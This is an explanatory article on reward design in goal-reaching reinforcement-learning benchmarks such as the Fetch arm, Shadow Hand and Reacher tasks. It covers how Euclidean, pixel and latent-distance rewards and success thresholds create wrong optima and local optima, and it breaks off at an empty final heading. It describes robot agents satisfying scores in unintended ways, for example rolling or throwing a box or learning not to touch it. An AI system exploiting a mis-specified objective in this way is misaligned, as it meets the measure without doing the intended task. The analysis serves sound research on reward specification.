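# Unintended behaviour from Euclidean and latent-space distance rewards in goal-reaching benchmarks

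## How goal-reaching benchmarks state a goal and score it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes an environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. In the simplest version the task is always the same, but in a goal-reaching benchmark the environment draws a new target at the start of each attempt, or episode. The target might be a spot on a table where a box should end up. The agent receives the target along with the observation, and the reward depends on how close the agent comes to achieving it. A policy that takes the target as an input and is trained on many targets is called a goal-conditioned policy.

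Training an agent to reach a goal requires a numerical measure of how close it is. Four scoring rules are common: whether an object lies within a fixed tolerance of the target, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two, the difference between two camera images, and the distance between compressed encodings of those images. All four take little compute and work for any target. However, they only approximate what the designer meant, so an agent that scores well sometimes behaves in unintended ways.

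### Four tasks for a robot arm

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert et al., 2018) introduced four simulated tasks for the Fetch, a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom and a two-fingered gripper. In Reach, the arm moves its gripper to a target point. In Push, it moves a box across a table to a target, with its fingers locked so that it cannot grasp the box. In Slide, the target is beyond the arm's reach on a long, slippery table, so the arm has to hit a puck with the right force for friction to stop it at the target. In PickAndPlace, the arm can grasp the box, and the target may be on the table or in the air above it.

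The agent acts 25 times a second. Each action is four numbers, three for the movement of the gripper and one for the fingers. An episode lasts 50 actions, or two seconds, by default. It does not stop early when the agent succeeds, because the arm is supposed to get the box to the target and keep it there.

In all four tasks the target is a point, three numbers in all. This is the desired goal. The achieved goal is the same three quantities measured in the current state: the position of the gripper in Reach, and the position of the box or puck in the others. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, who built an earlier version of three of these tasks, write this as a map $m$ from states to goals, with

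$$m(s) = s_{\text{object}}$$

The map from observation to achieved goal discards most of the observation. In the current version of *Push*, according to the Farama Foundation's page for the task, the agent observes 25 numbers, including the box's rotation, its linear and angular velocity, and the gripper's position. Three of the 25 make up the achieved goal. The agent can use the rest to choose actions, but the reward function never receives them.

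By default the reward has two values. Writing $g$ for the desired goal and $s'$ for the state after the action,

$$r_{\text{sparse}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \lVert m(s') - g \rVert < 0.05 \text{ m} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The 5 cm is the success threshold, or tolerance, and a reward of this shape is a sparse reward. Over an episode it adds up to minus the number of steps that the box spent outside the tolerance. (The same release contains tasks for a robotic hand, where the tolerances differ and some of them cover rotation.)

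Each task also has an optional dense version, which drops the tolerance and returns the negative distance at every step:

$$r_{\text{dense}} = -\lVert m(s') - g \rVert$$

Suppose a push moves the box from 30 cm to 10 cm from the goal. The sparse reward is −1 before and after the push. The dense reward rises from −0.30 to −0.10, so the agent gets some credit for the push. Inside the tolerance, the sparse reward is 0 at both 4 cm and 1 cm, while the dense reward is still higher at 1 cm. In the post announcing the tasks, OpenAI encouraged everyone to use the sparse version, which it described as more realistic for robotics.

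### Hindsight relabelling

An untrained arm will almost never stop a puck within 5 cm of a target it cannot reach, so under the sparse reward, early episodes return −1 at every step and give the agent nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this with hindsight experience replay (HER), also known as hindsight relabelling. After an episode, the algorithm stores the recorded steps a second time with the puck's final position as the desired goal, and recomputes the rewards. The second copy contains a success, from which the agent can learn how to get a puck to that position. A variant that worked better takes the substitute goals from random later moments of the same episode.

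Relabelling the goal is legitimate because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the puck responds, so the recorded physics stays true under any goal. It requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from actions its current policy would not choose. To show the benefit, Andrychowicz and colleagues used a toy problem in which the agent flips one bit per step and gets −1 until its string matches a random target string. A standard algorithm solved this for strings of up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with relabelling solved it for up to 50.

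Relabelling needs a reward that a program can recompute for a goal that was not set during the episode. Plappert and colleagues designed their interface around this requirement. Each observation is a dictionary with three entries, `observation`, `desired_goal` and `achieved_goal`, and callers can use the reward function directly. In the version documented on the Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* page, `compute_reward` takes an achieved goal, a desired goal of the caller's choice and a dictionary of extra information, and returns the reward for that pair. A distance rule can score any such pair, whereas a person's verdict that an episode failed applies only to the goal they judged it against. This is probably a good part of the reason these benchmarks score by distance, and it encourages designers to limit goals to quantities that are easy to measure.

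### Goals as pictures

The Fetch rewards use exact coordinates from the simulator. A robot with a camera does not get these directly. One alternative is to give the agent a goal image, which is a picture of the finished scene. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) defines the task as one where the policy receives the current camera observation and a goal observation, and its actions should change the world until the camera's view matches the goal.

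A three-number position goal leaves out the box's rotation and the whole arm, while an image goal includes everything in view, such as the box, the arm and the arm's shadow, whether or not the person who took the picture cared about it. A designer who switches from positions to images therefore tends to go from specifying too little to specifying too much.

The images still need a scoring rule. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, tried three on a simulated task in which an arm pushes a small puck. Pixel distance is the average squared difference between the current image and the goal image, pixel by pixel. For latent distance, an encoder (a neural network, in their case part of a variational autoencoder) first compresses each image into a short vector, the latent, and the reward is the negative Euclidean distance between the two latents:

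$$r = -\lVert e(s) - e(g) \rVert$$

where $e$ is the encoder, and $s$ and $g$ are the current image and the goal image. Nair and colleagues also tried a weighted version of latent distance, in which a dimension of the latent counts for more when the encoder is more certain of its value. Between these runs they changed only the reward function and left the rest of the method alone. They could do this because a scoring rule involves two choices that do not depend on each other. The designer chooses what to compare, which may be positions, pixels or latents, and then how to turn the comparison into a reward, by a threshold or by a dense distance.

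*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) applies a threshold to images, giving a positive reward only when the current image is identical to the goal image. Two camera images of a moving robot are practically never identical, so an agent pursuing a fixed goal image would practically never receive that reward. Relabelling solves this problem by replacing the original goal with an image the agent did reach, so that the two images match exactly and the reward is positive.

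| What the reward compares | Threshold | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| State (positions) | 0 within 5 cm of the target, −1 outside: the default Fetch tasks of Plappert and colleagues | Negative distance in metres: the dense Fetch variants |
| Image (pixels or latents) | Positive only if the current image is the goal image: *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* | Negative pixel distance or negative latent distance: Nair and colleagues |

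Researchers also choose what the agent observes. *Multitask Environments for RL* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues), the library of environments used in the pushing experiments, stores state and image versions of the observation, the desired goal and the achieved goal in one dictionary. A researcher can therefore give the policy exact coordinates as its observation and an image as its goal. This helps with debugging, because if such an agent fails, poor perception of the current scene is not the cause.

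### Wrong optima and local optima

Scores of this kind lead to unintended behaviour by two routes, and people often run them together.

A wrong optimum is a state that gets the best score, or ties for the best, without being the intended outcome. It exists when the comparison leaves out a feature that the designer cares about. For example, a box that the arm has rolled onto another face gets the same score of 0 as an upright box, provided it is at the right spot on the table. This outcome is plausible, since Plappert and colleagues describe the behaviour that agents usually learn in Push as a mixture of pushing and rolling. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the designer's intention. The Fetch tasks specify a position, so the rolled box is a success by that standard, but rolling would be a failure if the goal were to move a full cup across the table.

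A distance reward can also mislead an agent when the best score is at the goal. Suppose a low rail runs across the table between the box and its target. Pushing the box towards the target improves the score until the box rests against the rail, and every way round the rail begins by increasing the distance. The box is then in a local optimum, a state that is not the best-scoring one but that small changes only make worse. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) makes the general point for dense distance rewards. A state with the best possible distance score also achieves the goal, so the reward preserves the optimum of the sparse task. But it can add local optima that the sparse reward does not have, because an agent may need to move away from the goal to reach it. Straight-line distance can therefore be a poor guide to reachability, the number of steps from one state to another, which is what matters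 on such a table.

Partial scores can also mostly reward the wrong feature. If a goal image shows a large arm and a small box, an agent can get most of the possible improvement in score by matching the arm's pose and leaving the box where it was. A perfect match still requires the box to be in place, but the agent may never move it, because doing so means leaving the matching pose and lowering its score.

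An agent stuck in a local optimum has a mediocre score, so anyone who knows what a good score would be can see the problem, and better exploration or a longer planning horizon may get the agent out. An agent at a wrong optimum has a perfect score, and more training will not help because the reward does not distinguish its state from the intended one. Fixing this requires changing what the reward compares. The two faults can be hard to separate in practice. An encoder that drops the box from the latent entirely creates a wrong optimum, while one that keeps a faint trace of it only makes the box have very little effect on the reward.

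### Training reward and evaluation metric

Benchmarks compute a training reward, which the agent optimises, and an evaluation metric, which the researchers report, and the two need not agree. Plappert and colleagues trained agents on the sparse and on the dense reward, with and without HER, and judged all of them by the share of test episodes that succeed. Under this metric, an agent trained on the dense reward gets no credit for moving the box from 30 cm to 10 cm from the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave a reward at every step, but counted an episode as a success only if the object ended within 7 cm of the goal for pushing and pick-and-place, or within 20 cm for sliding.

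The gap between what the agent trains on and what researchers measure is wider when the agent learns from images. In their simulated experiments, Nair and colleagues trained the agent on camera images alone, then measured how far the objects and the arm were from their true target positions. Success or distance computed from true positions is ground truth, and an image-based agent never sees it. Because no simulator could supply the puck's position on their physical robot, the learning curve for pushing shows the latent-distance reward itself. That reward could in principle improve while the puck does not move, so the researchers also measured the puck's final distance from its goal by hand in 15 test runs.

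A separate metric can reveal this sort of failure when the reward rises and the metric does not. It helps only to the extent that it measures something the reward leaves out. The Fetch tasks are still used with the old success rule. In Galilai Group's *Gymnasium Robotics*, part of the documentation for a benchmark of world models (models that predict what an agent's actions will do), an episode succeeds when the gripper or the block comes within a short Euclidean distance of the goal coordinates. The sparse reward uses the same rule, so neither the reward nor the success rate depends on the block's orientation, and an agent can succeed in every episode of Push with the block turned any way.

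## Success thresholds and what they leave out

The designer of a tolerance test chooses which quantities to compare, how to combine their errors, and when in the episode to apply the test. Any of these choices can cause the test to count states as successes that the designer would have called failures.

The Fetch test compares only positions, so it leaves out the box's speed, its orientation and whether the gripper still holds it. In PickAndPlace, a thrown box scores 0 on every step that ends with it within 5 cm of the target, the same as a box held still there. The Farama Foundation describes Slide as a task in which the puck "comes to rest" on the goal, but a puck sliding through the goal earns the same reward while it is inside. These cases follow from the definition alone, and finding out whether trained agents end up in them takes an experiment.

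The tolerance is also wide compared with the objects. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' version of the tasks, the box and the puck are both 5 cm wide. The limit for pushing is 7 cm, so a push could count as a success even if the box stopped completely outside the spot it was meant to occupy. The limit for sliding is 20 cm, or four puck widths.

Most of these omissions are deliberate, and a test that compared everything would also cause problems. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) examines the opposite mistake in OGBench, a suite of tasks on which agents learn from recorded data. Official success depends on the configuration of the objects, but the full state also includes the robot's pose, the gripper's state and various velocities. If hindsight relabelling uses a whole recorded state as the substitute goal, the agent is trained to reproduce the arm's pose and speed as well as the object's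 position. The paper proposes relabelling with a set of acceptable states instead. In one variant, a query selects which predefined physical factors count, such as object position, object orientation, robot pose or gripper state.

The paper adds this method to five existing learning algorithms and changes only the relabelled goal and the success test, so any difference in results should come from what counts as the goal. The variant with named factors still needs someone to define them. It makes orientation easy to add to a goal, but a designer who does not think of orientation will still leave it out.

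### Position and rotation in the Shadow Hand tasks

The hand tasks of Plappert and colleagues include rotation. They use a simulated Shadow Dexterous Hand with 24 joints, 20 of which the agent can control independently. In most of the tasks, the hand has to turn a block, an egg or a pen to a target pose. The goal is seven numbers, three for position and four for rotation (a quaternion, a standard way of encoding a 3D rotation).

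| Object and variant | Position error allowed | Rotation error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Block or egg, full pose | 1 cm | 0.1 rad |
| Block or egg, rotation only | No target position | 0.1 rad |
| Pen, full pose | 5 cm | 0.1 rad, ignoring rotation about the pen's long axis |
| Pen, rotation only | No target position | 0.1 rad, ignoring rotation about the pen's long axis |

An angle of 0.1 rad is about 5.7 degrees. In the full-pose variants the object must pass both the position and rotation tests, so a block that is 0.9 cm off and 5 degrees askew succeeds, while a perfectly placed block that is 6 degrees askew fails. With separate tolerances, the designer does not have to decide how many centimetres of position error should count the same as one degree of rotation error, and the agent cannot make up for a bad rotation with a good position.

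Ignoring the pen's rotation about its long axis makes sense because a plain pen looks and works the same however it is rolled, but the same rule would be a bad choice for a screwdriver.

The rotation-only variants ignore position, so under the stated rule a block that has fallen off the palm still counts as a success if it lies at the target rotation. This should rarely happen by chance at a tolerance of 0.1 rad, but dropping objects is a real problem in these tasks. Plappert and colleagues do not describe a dropped object counting as a success, though they note that the pen in particular falls off the hand easily.

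HandReach has no object, and its test combines errors in a different way. The goal is 15 numbers, a target position for each of the five fingertips. With $p_i$ for the position of fingertip $i$ and $g_i$ for its target, Plappert and colleagues count the goal as achieved when

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \lVert p_i - g_i \rVert < 1 \text{ cm}$$

Averaging the fingertip errors allows one large error as long as the others are small. If four fingertips are exactly on target and the thumb is 4.9 cm away, the mean error is 4.9 / 5 = 0.98 cm, and the pose counts as a success. If all five fingertips are 1.1 cm away, the pose counts as a failure, although it is better for most purposes.

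Two other rules would reject the hand with the misplaced thumb. One would require the largest of the five errors to be below 1 cm. The other would treat the 15 numbers as one vector and require the Euclidean length of the difference, which here is 4.9 cm, to be below 1 cm. This second rule is much stricter than the mean. Five fingertips that are each 0.5 cm off give a length of about 1.1 cm and fail. "Within 1 cm" describes all of these rules, so comparing HandReach results requires checking which one the code applies. Success rates alone are not enough to tell whether trained hands settle into poses with one stray finger.

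### When the test applies

Because a Fetch episode continues after a success, researchers who report a success rate have to decide which of its steps count.

This matters most in Slide, because the arm cannot correct the puck once it is out of reach. The table shows three hypothetical pucks in a 50-step episode. The last row assumes a reward of −1 for each step before contact and 0 on contact.

| Scoring rule | Crosses the goal region during steps 20–24 and slides on | Enters at step 30 and stops there | Is inside for steps 48–50, still moving |
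|---|---|---|---|
| Success at any step | Success | Success | Success |
| Success at the last step | Failure | Success | Success |
| Total sparse reward over 50 steps | −45 | −29 | −47 |
| Total reward if the episode ends on first contact | −19 | −29 | −47 |

A test that counts success at any step gives full credit to a puck that only passes through the goal. A test that checks only the last step mostly rewards stopping at the goal, but it also accepts a moving puck that happens to be there at that step. Summing the sparse reward over the episode favours arriving early and staying. Ending the episode on first contact favours a puck that overshoots over one that stops, since nothing after contact affects the score.

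Andrychowicz and colleagues judged success at the last step in their robot tasks, but in their bit-flipping problem they counted reaching the target at any step. The difference is reasonable because an agent that has to flip a bit at every step cannot stay at the target string.

*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) proposes training an agent to maximise the highest (discounted) reward it gets at any moment of an episode, instead of the sum. The paper tested this on Slide and Push with 100-step episodes, counting an episode as a success if the goal was reached at any step. With the negative distance to the goal as the reward, a version of the standard TD3 algorithm modified in this way learned to reach the goal in both tasks, while ordinary TD3 failed completely. The lenient success test does not account for ordinary TD3's failure, because a puck that reaches the goal and stays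 there also passes. However, the test does not measure how many of the successful pucks in Slide came to rest, and an agent trained on its best single moment has no incentive to make them stop.

Even an any-step test can miss a fast puck. The agent acts every 0.04 seconds and the goal region is 10 cm across, so a puck moving faster than 2.5 metres per second can cross the region between two measurements.

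*Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (Sohn, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that if a single goal state ends the episode and is the only state with a positive reward, a policy that always takes a shortest path to it is optimal. In Slide, if the episode ends at the goal and the success test checks only position, the best policy therefore hits the puck as hard as it can while still registering a contact. This is an inference from the result and does not depend on anyone having trained such an agent.

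*CEIP* (2022) uses a version of Reach in which the gripper has to get to the target as quickly as possible and stay there, with the usual sparse reward. Even a perfect agent scores around −10 because of the steps it spends travelling to the target, which is about 30 cm away.

*Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via f-Advantage Regression* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports a discounted sum of the sparse reward, in which earlier steps count for more, because this favours agents that reach the goal quickly and stay there. Its method scored 28.2 on Reach and 2.47 on Slide, but the Slide score could be low because few pucks reach the goal, because they arrive late or because they do not stay. The paper also reports the success rate at the end of the episode and, since neither score reflects precision inside the tolerance, the final distance to the goal.

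The maze tasks in the same library as the Fetch tasks let the researcher choose what happens when the agent reaches the goal. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*, a continuing maze task can either leave the goal in place, so reward accumulates for as long as the agent stays near it, or move the goal each time the agent arrives. If the goal moves, the agent earns nothing by waiting there, so the same threshold rewards reaching one target after another.

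### Success that the agent did not earn

An episode can also begin with the goal already achieved. In the pushing task of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the starting position of the box and the target both come from the same 30 cm square. For two points drawn independently and uniformly from a square with side $L$, the chance that they lie within a distance $r$ of each other (for $r \le L$) is

$$P = \frac{\pi r^2}{L^2} - \frac{8 r^3}{3 L^3} + \frac{r^4}{2 L^4}$$

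With $L$ = 30 cm, this is about 7.5% for a 5 cm tolerance and about 14% for 7 cm. An arm that never moved would succeed in that share of episodes and get the best possible return in each one.

Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided this by discarding every start in which the goal was already satisfied. The percentages are therefore calculations of what their layout would have produced without that step. The share in any other version depends on how it places the box, and it can change between releases. The Farama Foundation's version history lists a fix to the reset function in version 3 of the Fetch tasks, and another in version 4 because the initial state did not match the documentation. Researchers can measure the share for a particular version by running a policy that does nothing, and a low success rate on Push means little without that comparison.

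Another solution is to keep starts and goals apart so that no episode can start already solved. *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (2019) modifies Push so that the box starts somewhere on one line and the target lies on a parallel line 30 cm away. In its version of Slide, the lines are 60 cm apart.

Hindsight relabelling brings back a form of the same problem. Suppose the arm moves for a whole episode without touching the box. The achieved goal is always the box's unchanged position, so that position becomes the substitute goal whichever later moment the algorithm picks. The relabelled reward is 0 at every step, and the agent's memory now contains 50 arm movements with the maximum reward.

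Manela and Biess (2019), in *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization*, found that hindsight relabelling can make useless actions appear to succeed, and named Push as a task where this happens often. They explained the problem with a modified bit-flipping task that has an extra action, which changes no bits and ends the episode. After relabelling, this action always appears to succeed.

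The relabelled records are true, since leaving the box alone is correct when the target is where the box already is. But they cause harm when the network generalises from them to targets elsewhere and treats missing the box as a good action there too.

Manela and Biess's repair is a filter that drops a relabelled step before storage if the state before the action already satisfied the substitute goal. This probably has a drawback in tasks like Push, where the agent is supposed to keep the box at the target after getting it there, because the filter also removes relabelled examples of the agent keeping it there.

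They reported large improvements over ordinary relabelling on three ball-throwing tasks they built themselves, not on the Fetch tasks. Their paper also introduces a way of choosing more useful substitute goals, but it does not work when the object can start inside the goal region. The mechanism is clear for Push, but how much it affects training is not known. It does not prevent learning, because Andrychowicz and colleagues solved pushing almost perfectly without a filter. Plappert and colleagues described a related bias, in which an action that moves the agent to a random state and ends the episode looks perfect in hindsight. They thought it could make training impossible in very random environments, but had not noticed it in practice.

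Some tasks are too easy for success to be informative. Plappert and colleagues found that even partly broken implementations sometimes learned successful policies for FetchReach, and warned against drawing conclusions from that task alone. Unlike most of the problems above, this one has been observed in practice. FetchReach is still useful for detecting methods that do not work at all.

### The case for thresholds, and minimum-time rewards

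Plappert and colleagues, who designed these tasks, recommend success thresholds despite how much they leave out, partly because a threshold does not dictate a strategy. To turn a block in the hand, for example, it may be best to get a proper grip before rotating it. A dense distance reward pushes the agent to rotate the block towards the target straight away, whereas a threshold allows any route to the goal. Plappert and colleagues also argue that a sparse reward makes it easier to learn the value function (the network's estimate of future reward), because the function only has to separate successful states from failed ones instead of approximating a complicated function of distances and rotations.

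Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested this more directly. Their main example is Reacher, in which an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target on a plane and keep it there. They trained the same algorithm with three rewards:

- The guiding reward is +1 inside the target and the negative distance to it outside. Episodes last 1,000 steps.
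- The contact reward is +1 inside the target and 0 outside, also for 1,000 steps.
- The minimum-time reward is −1 on every step until the fingertip reaches the target with near-zero velocity, which ends the episode.

Under the minimum-time reward, the undiscounted total is minus the number of steps taken, so the agent maximises it by reaching the target as soon as possible. If the agent runs out of time, the arm moves to a new starting position, but the target and the running total stay the same. The reset can also carry a penalty. Giving up therefore never produces a better total than carrying on. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps gets a total of −385.

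Over 30 training runs for each reward, agents learned fastest with the guiding reward, and results varied more among minimum-time agents. However, when Vasan and colleagues ran each final policy for 500 episodes of 5,000 steps, the minimum-time policies reached the target about three times faster than the guiding-reward policies on the easy version of the task and about twice as fast on the hard version, which has a smaller target. They also stayed inside the target longer. Even when scored by the guiding reward, they did about as well as the guiding-reward policies on the easy version and better on the hard one.

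Agents trained on the guiding or contact reward did poorly on the minimum-time task because they struggled to slow to near-zero velocity at the target. Neither reward includes speed, and the agents failed to learn to control it even though they had a strong incentive to stay inside the target.

The main result is also harder to interpret because the minimum-time version differs from the contact version in both its constant reward of −1 per step and its inclusion of velocity in the success test. The experiment does not separate these differences, so the longer stays on target may owe as much to the stricter test as to the constant −1. The stricter test is less able to explain the advantage in speed, since having to stop should, if anything, slow an agent down. That advantage possibly arises because, in a 1,000-step episode with +1 for each step on target, arriving 50 steps late reduces the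 undiscounted total by only about 5%, which gives the agent little incentive to hurry.

Under a minimum-time reward, an agent that never reaches the goal by accident earns the same reward at every step, so it has nothing to learn from. Vasan and colleagues found that they could predict whether training would work by counting how often the untrained policy hit the target. They treated 10 hits in 20,000 steps as enough. The count depends on the time limit, and a longer limit can lower it, because an arm can spend a long episode stuck somewhere uninformative. On a physical Franka arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 hits each, while a limit of 30 seconds gave about 8. Vasan and colleagues concluded that the time limit should be tuned rather than treated as part of the task.

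They then used this reward to train four physical robots from camera images, with five runs per robot. All four learned their tasks with 1 to 4.5 hours of robot experience. On the two robots where they compared the rewards, the minimum-time policies were only slightly faster than the guiding-reward policies and stayed on target longer. This is much weaker support than the simulated results provide.

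The success tests for the physical robots used apparent size in the camera image as a proxy for distance. The Franka arm had to bring its wrist camera close to a bean bag, and the episode ended when the bag filled more than 12% of the image. A mobile robot had to approach a green sticky note until it filled at least 20%. As described, neither test includes speed, so unlike the simulated arm, these robots did not have to stop at the target.

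The tolerance can also change during training. Vasan and colleagues demonstrated this on two of the arms, starting with a loose threshold and tightening it over 200,000 steps. An untrained arm then hits the target often enough to learn, and the final policy still has to meet a strict test. Tightening the tolerance requires the agent to be more precise, but it does not make the test cover any quantity it had left out.

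## Euclidean distance as a dense reward on robot manipulation tasks

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the dense distance reward adds up to

$$R = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert m(s_t) - g \rVert$$

where $s_t$ is the state after action $t$. The agent gets credit for partial progress, but in manipulation tasks this help starts late, because the formula includes the position of the object and not that of the gripper. Until the arm touches the box, every action earns the same reward, whether or not it brings the gripper closer. After contact every push changes the reward, and a push in the wrong direction lowers it at every remaining step unless the arm brings the box back.

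### When it pays to leave the box alone

In a made-up example of this effect, an agent that is still unskilled has 50 steps to move a box to a target 20 cm away.

| What the agent does | Average distance | Dense return | Sparse return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box alone | 20 cm | −10 | −50 |
| Tries, and it goes well | 10 cm | −5 | Above −50 |
| Tries, and it goes badly | 35 cm | −17.5 | −50 |

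If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its expected dense return is $-5p - 17.5(1-p)$. This beats the −10 from leaving the box alone only if $p$ is above 60%. An untrained agent's pushes succeed much less often than that, so it does better by avoiding the box and never gets the practice that would raise $p$. Under the sparse reward, leaving the box alone returns the minimum of −50. A failed attempt cannot score lower, so any chance of success makes trying worthwhile.

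The numbers barely depend on the episode length. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.98, so each later reward counts 2% less than the one before, and they treated the last step of an episode as if the episode continued forever. If a box stays 20 cm from its target, the total discounted reward is therefore −0.2 / (1 − 0.98) = −10 with the distance reward and −1 / (1 − 0.98) = −50 with the sparse reward.

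Avoiding the box is a local optimum because small changes to the agent's behaviour look bad, and they look bad only because the agent is unskilled. No rail or wall blocks the box, so the arm could push it straight to the target, and a policy that did so would get a much better return.

Lifting adds another problem. Suppose the target is 20 cm above the table and 15 cm to one side of the box, so the distance is 25 cm. If the arm pushes the box along the table until it is directly under the target, the distance falls to 20 cm, although the agent has made no progress on lifting. If the reward uses squared distance, the same push removes 36% of the penalty (from 625 to 400) instead of 20%.

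From the starting position, lifting the box would increase the reward more than pushing it, because the first centimetre of lift would shorten the distance to the target by about 0.8 cm and the first centimetre sideways by about 0.6 cm. But to lift the box, the agent has to open the fingers, place them around the box and close them, and these actions do not increase the reward because the box does not move. Pushing only requires contact. Once the box is under the target, a clumsy attempt at a grasp can also knock it away from the best position the agent has found so far.

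### The shaped rewards in *Hindsight Experience Replay*

Andrychowicz and colleagues tried replacing the sparse reward with distance-based ones in their pushing, sliding and pick-and-place tasks. Adding to or replacing a reward to guide learning is known as reward shaping. Their shaped rewards had the form

$$r = \lambda \lVert g - s_{\text{object}} \rVert^p - \lVert g - s'_{\text{object}} \rVert^p$$

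where $s$ is the state before the action, $s'$ is the state after it, $\lambda$ is 0 or 1, and $p$ is 1 or 2. With $\lambda = 0$, the reward is minus the distance, or minus its square. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the amount by which the action reduced the distance or the squared distance. An untouched box then earns 0 per step instead of a steady penalty, and without discounting, the rewards of an episode add up to the starting value minus the final one. Wrong pushes still cost something. In the example above, an attempt that ends with the box 35 cm from its target would score −0.15, against 0 for leaving it alone.

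Andrychowicz and colleagues used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains a policy together with a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. They ran it with and without hindsight relabelling. Neither version solved any of the three tasks with any of the shaped rewards, the best of which was the negative squared distance. With the sparse reward and relabelling, the same algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

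They also tried rescaling the distances to match the range of the sparse reward, clipping large distances, and adding a simple term that encouraged the gripper to move towards the object. None of these changes led to successful training. The gripper term gives the agent a signal before the gripper touches the object, so its failure suggests that the lack of this early signal was not the only obstacle.

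Andrychowicz and colleagues suggested two causes. One is that the shaped reward is very different from the success condition, which is only that the object is within some radius of the goal at the end of the episode. The other is that shaped rewards penalise moving the box in the wrong direction, which may hinder exploration. They wrote that this can cause an agent that cannot manipulate the box precisely to learn "not to touch the box at all", and that they noticed this in some of their experiments.

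So the avoidance in the worked example did occur in practice. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not count the runs in which it happened or link it to a particular task or reward, so it is unclear how much of the failure it explains. They also limited their conclusion to simple shaping that uses no knowledge of the task. They noted that every task has some reward that makes it easy, but that finding this reward can take about as much work as programming the behaviour directly. Minus the squared distance was enough in their bit-flipping problem, where the agent changes the bits directly and each flip makes one bit either right or wrong.

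### Dense and sparse rewards on the released benchmark

The following year, Plappert and colleagues compared the sparse and dense rewards on the released Fetch and hand tasks. They trained DDPG with and without HER on each reward, using five random seeds for each combination. Training lasted 50 epochs of 1,900 episodes on the easier tasks and 200 epochs on the others. After each epoch they ran 190 test episodes without exploration noise, and they reported the median success rate across seeds.

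| Tasks | DDPG with HER | DDPG without HER |
|---|---|---|
| FetchReach | Solved with either reward | Solved with either reward |
| FetchPush, FetchSlide, FetchPickAndPlace | Best with the sparse reward, but also learned from the dense one | Clearly worse than with HER; usually learned more easily from the dense reward |
| Hand tasks | Much better with the sparse reward; at least partly successful on every task, with the pen not fully solved | Often learned nothing |

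FetchReach has no object to move. The distance is measured from the gripper to the target, so every action changes it, and there is no box to avoid. The same was true of the two-jointed Reacher arm used by Vasan and colleagues, which learned fastest when the reward included a distance term. The trouble with dense rewards therefore seems to come more from the need to move an object than from the use of distance.

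In the other tasks, the better reward depended on the algorithm. Without relabelling, an agent trained on the sparse reward may never encounter a success, so even a misleading distance signal is useful. Relabelling gives the agent successful examples from the start, which removes the main reason to use a dense reward.

Plappert and colleagues gave two explanations for why the sparse reward did better under HER: its value function is simpler, and it does not bias the agent towards one strategy. Both should also apply to DDPG without HER, yet that usually did better with the dense reward. If the explanations are right, these advantages only matter once relabelling has dealt with the lack of successes. The benchmark runs did not test either explanation separately.

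These results also conflict with the earlier experiment, in which DDPG with HER failed on every task with every shaped reward. *ARCHER* (2018) supports the earlier finding. It uses the negative distance between the achieved and desired goals as its shaped reward, and describes ordinary HER as performing poorly on tasks with such a reward. But Plappert and colleagues' result shows that HER can work with a shaped reward.

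The best shaped reward in the earlier experiment used squared distance, which is much smaller than plain distance near the target. With distances in metres, it is 0.01 at 10 cm, a tenth of the plain distance. The later policies also observed the object's rotation and velocity, which the earlier ones did not. An agent that can see how the box is moving can probably push it more accurately, and the worked example suggests that accuracy determines whether trying is worthwhile. This explanation is a guess, since nobody varied these factors one at a time.

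Because the benchmark judged every agent by its success rate, agents trained with the dense reward could also have learned more than the results show. Using true positions does not always give the best result among dense rewards either. When Nair and colleagues tested agents with two pucks, an agent rewarded by true distance did worse than one rewarded by latent distance.

### Adding position and rotation errors

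The hand tasks raise a question that the Fetch tasks avoid. Their success test gives position and rotation separate tolerances, but a dense reward is a single number, so it has to combine the two errors. Plappert and colleagues describe the dense case as including both the Euclidean distance between positions and the difference between two rotations. In general form, the reward is

$$r = -(w\, d_{\text{pos}} + d_{\text{rot}})$$

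with $d_{\text{pos}}$ in metres, $d_{\text{rot}}$ in radians and a weight $w$ that somebody has to choose.

Suppose $w = 1$. In the full-pose block task, an object at the edge of both tolerances is 1 cm and 0.1 rad off. The position error contributes 0.01 to the penalty and the rotation error contributes 0.1, ten times as much. A 0.1 rad improvement in rotation would therefore offset up to 10 cm of extra position error. A weight of 10 would make the two contributions equal at the edge of the tolerances.

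The weight can also determine whether dropping the block increases the reward. A block that is in place on the palm but half a turn (about 3.14 rad) from its target rotation has a penalty of 3.14 at any weight. A block that has fallen 30 cm and landed 1 rad from its target rotation has a penalty of 1.3 with $w = 1$ and 4 with $w = 10$. The fallen block therefore gets the higher reward with $w = 1$ and the lower reward with $w = 10$, although neither block passes the success test.

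No single weight is right for every stage of the task. A weight that balances the position and rotation errors near the goal may not balance them at the start, when the block could be half a turn off but only a centimetre out of place. For any positive weight, the best score still requires both errors to be zero, but the weight affects which partial solutions score well, and so which local optima an agent is likely to settle in.

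### Staged rewards and the flipped brick

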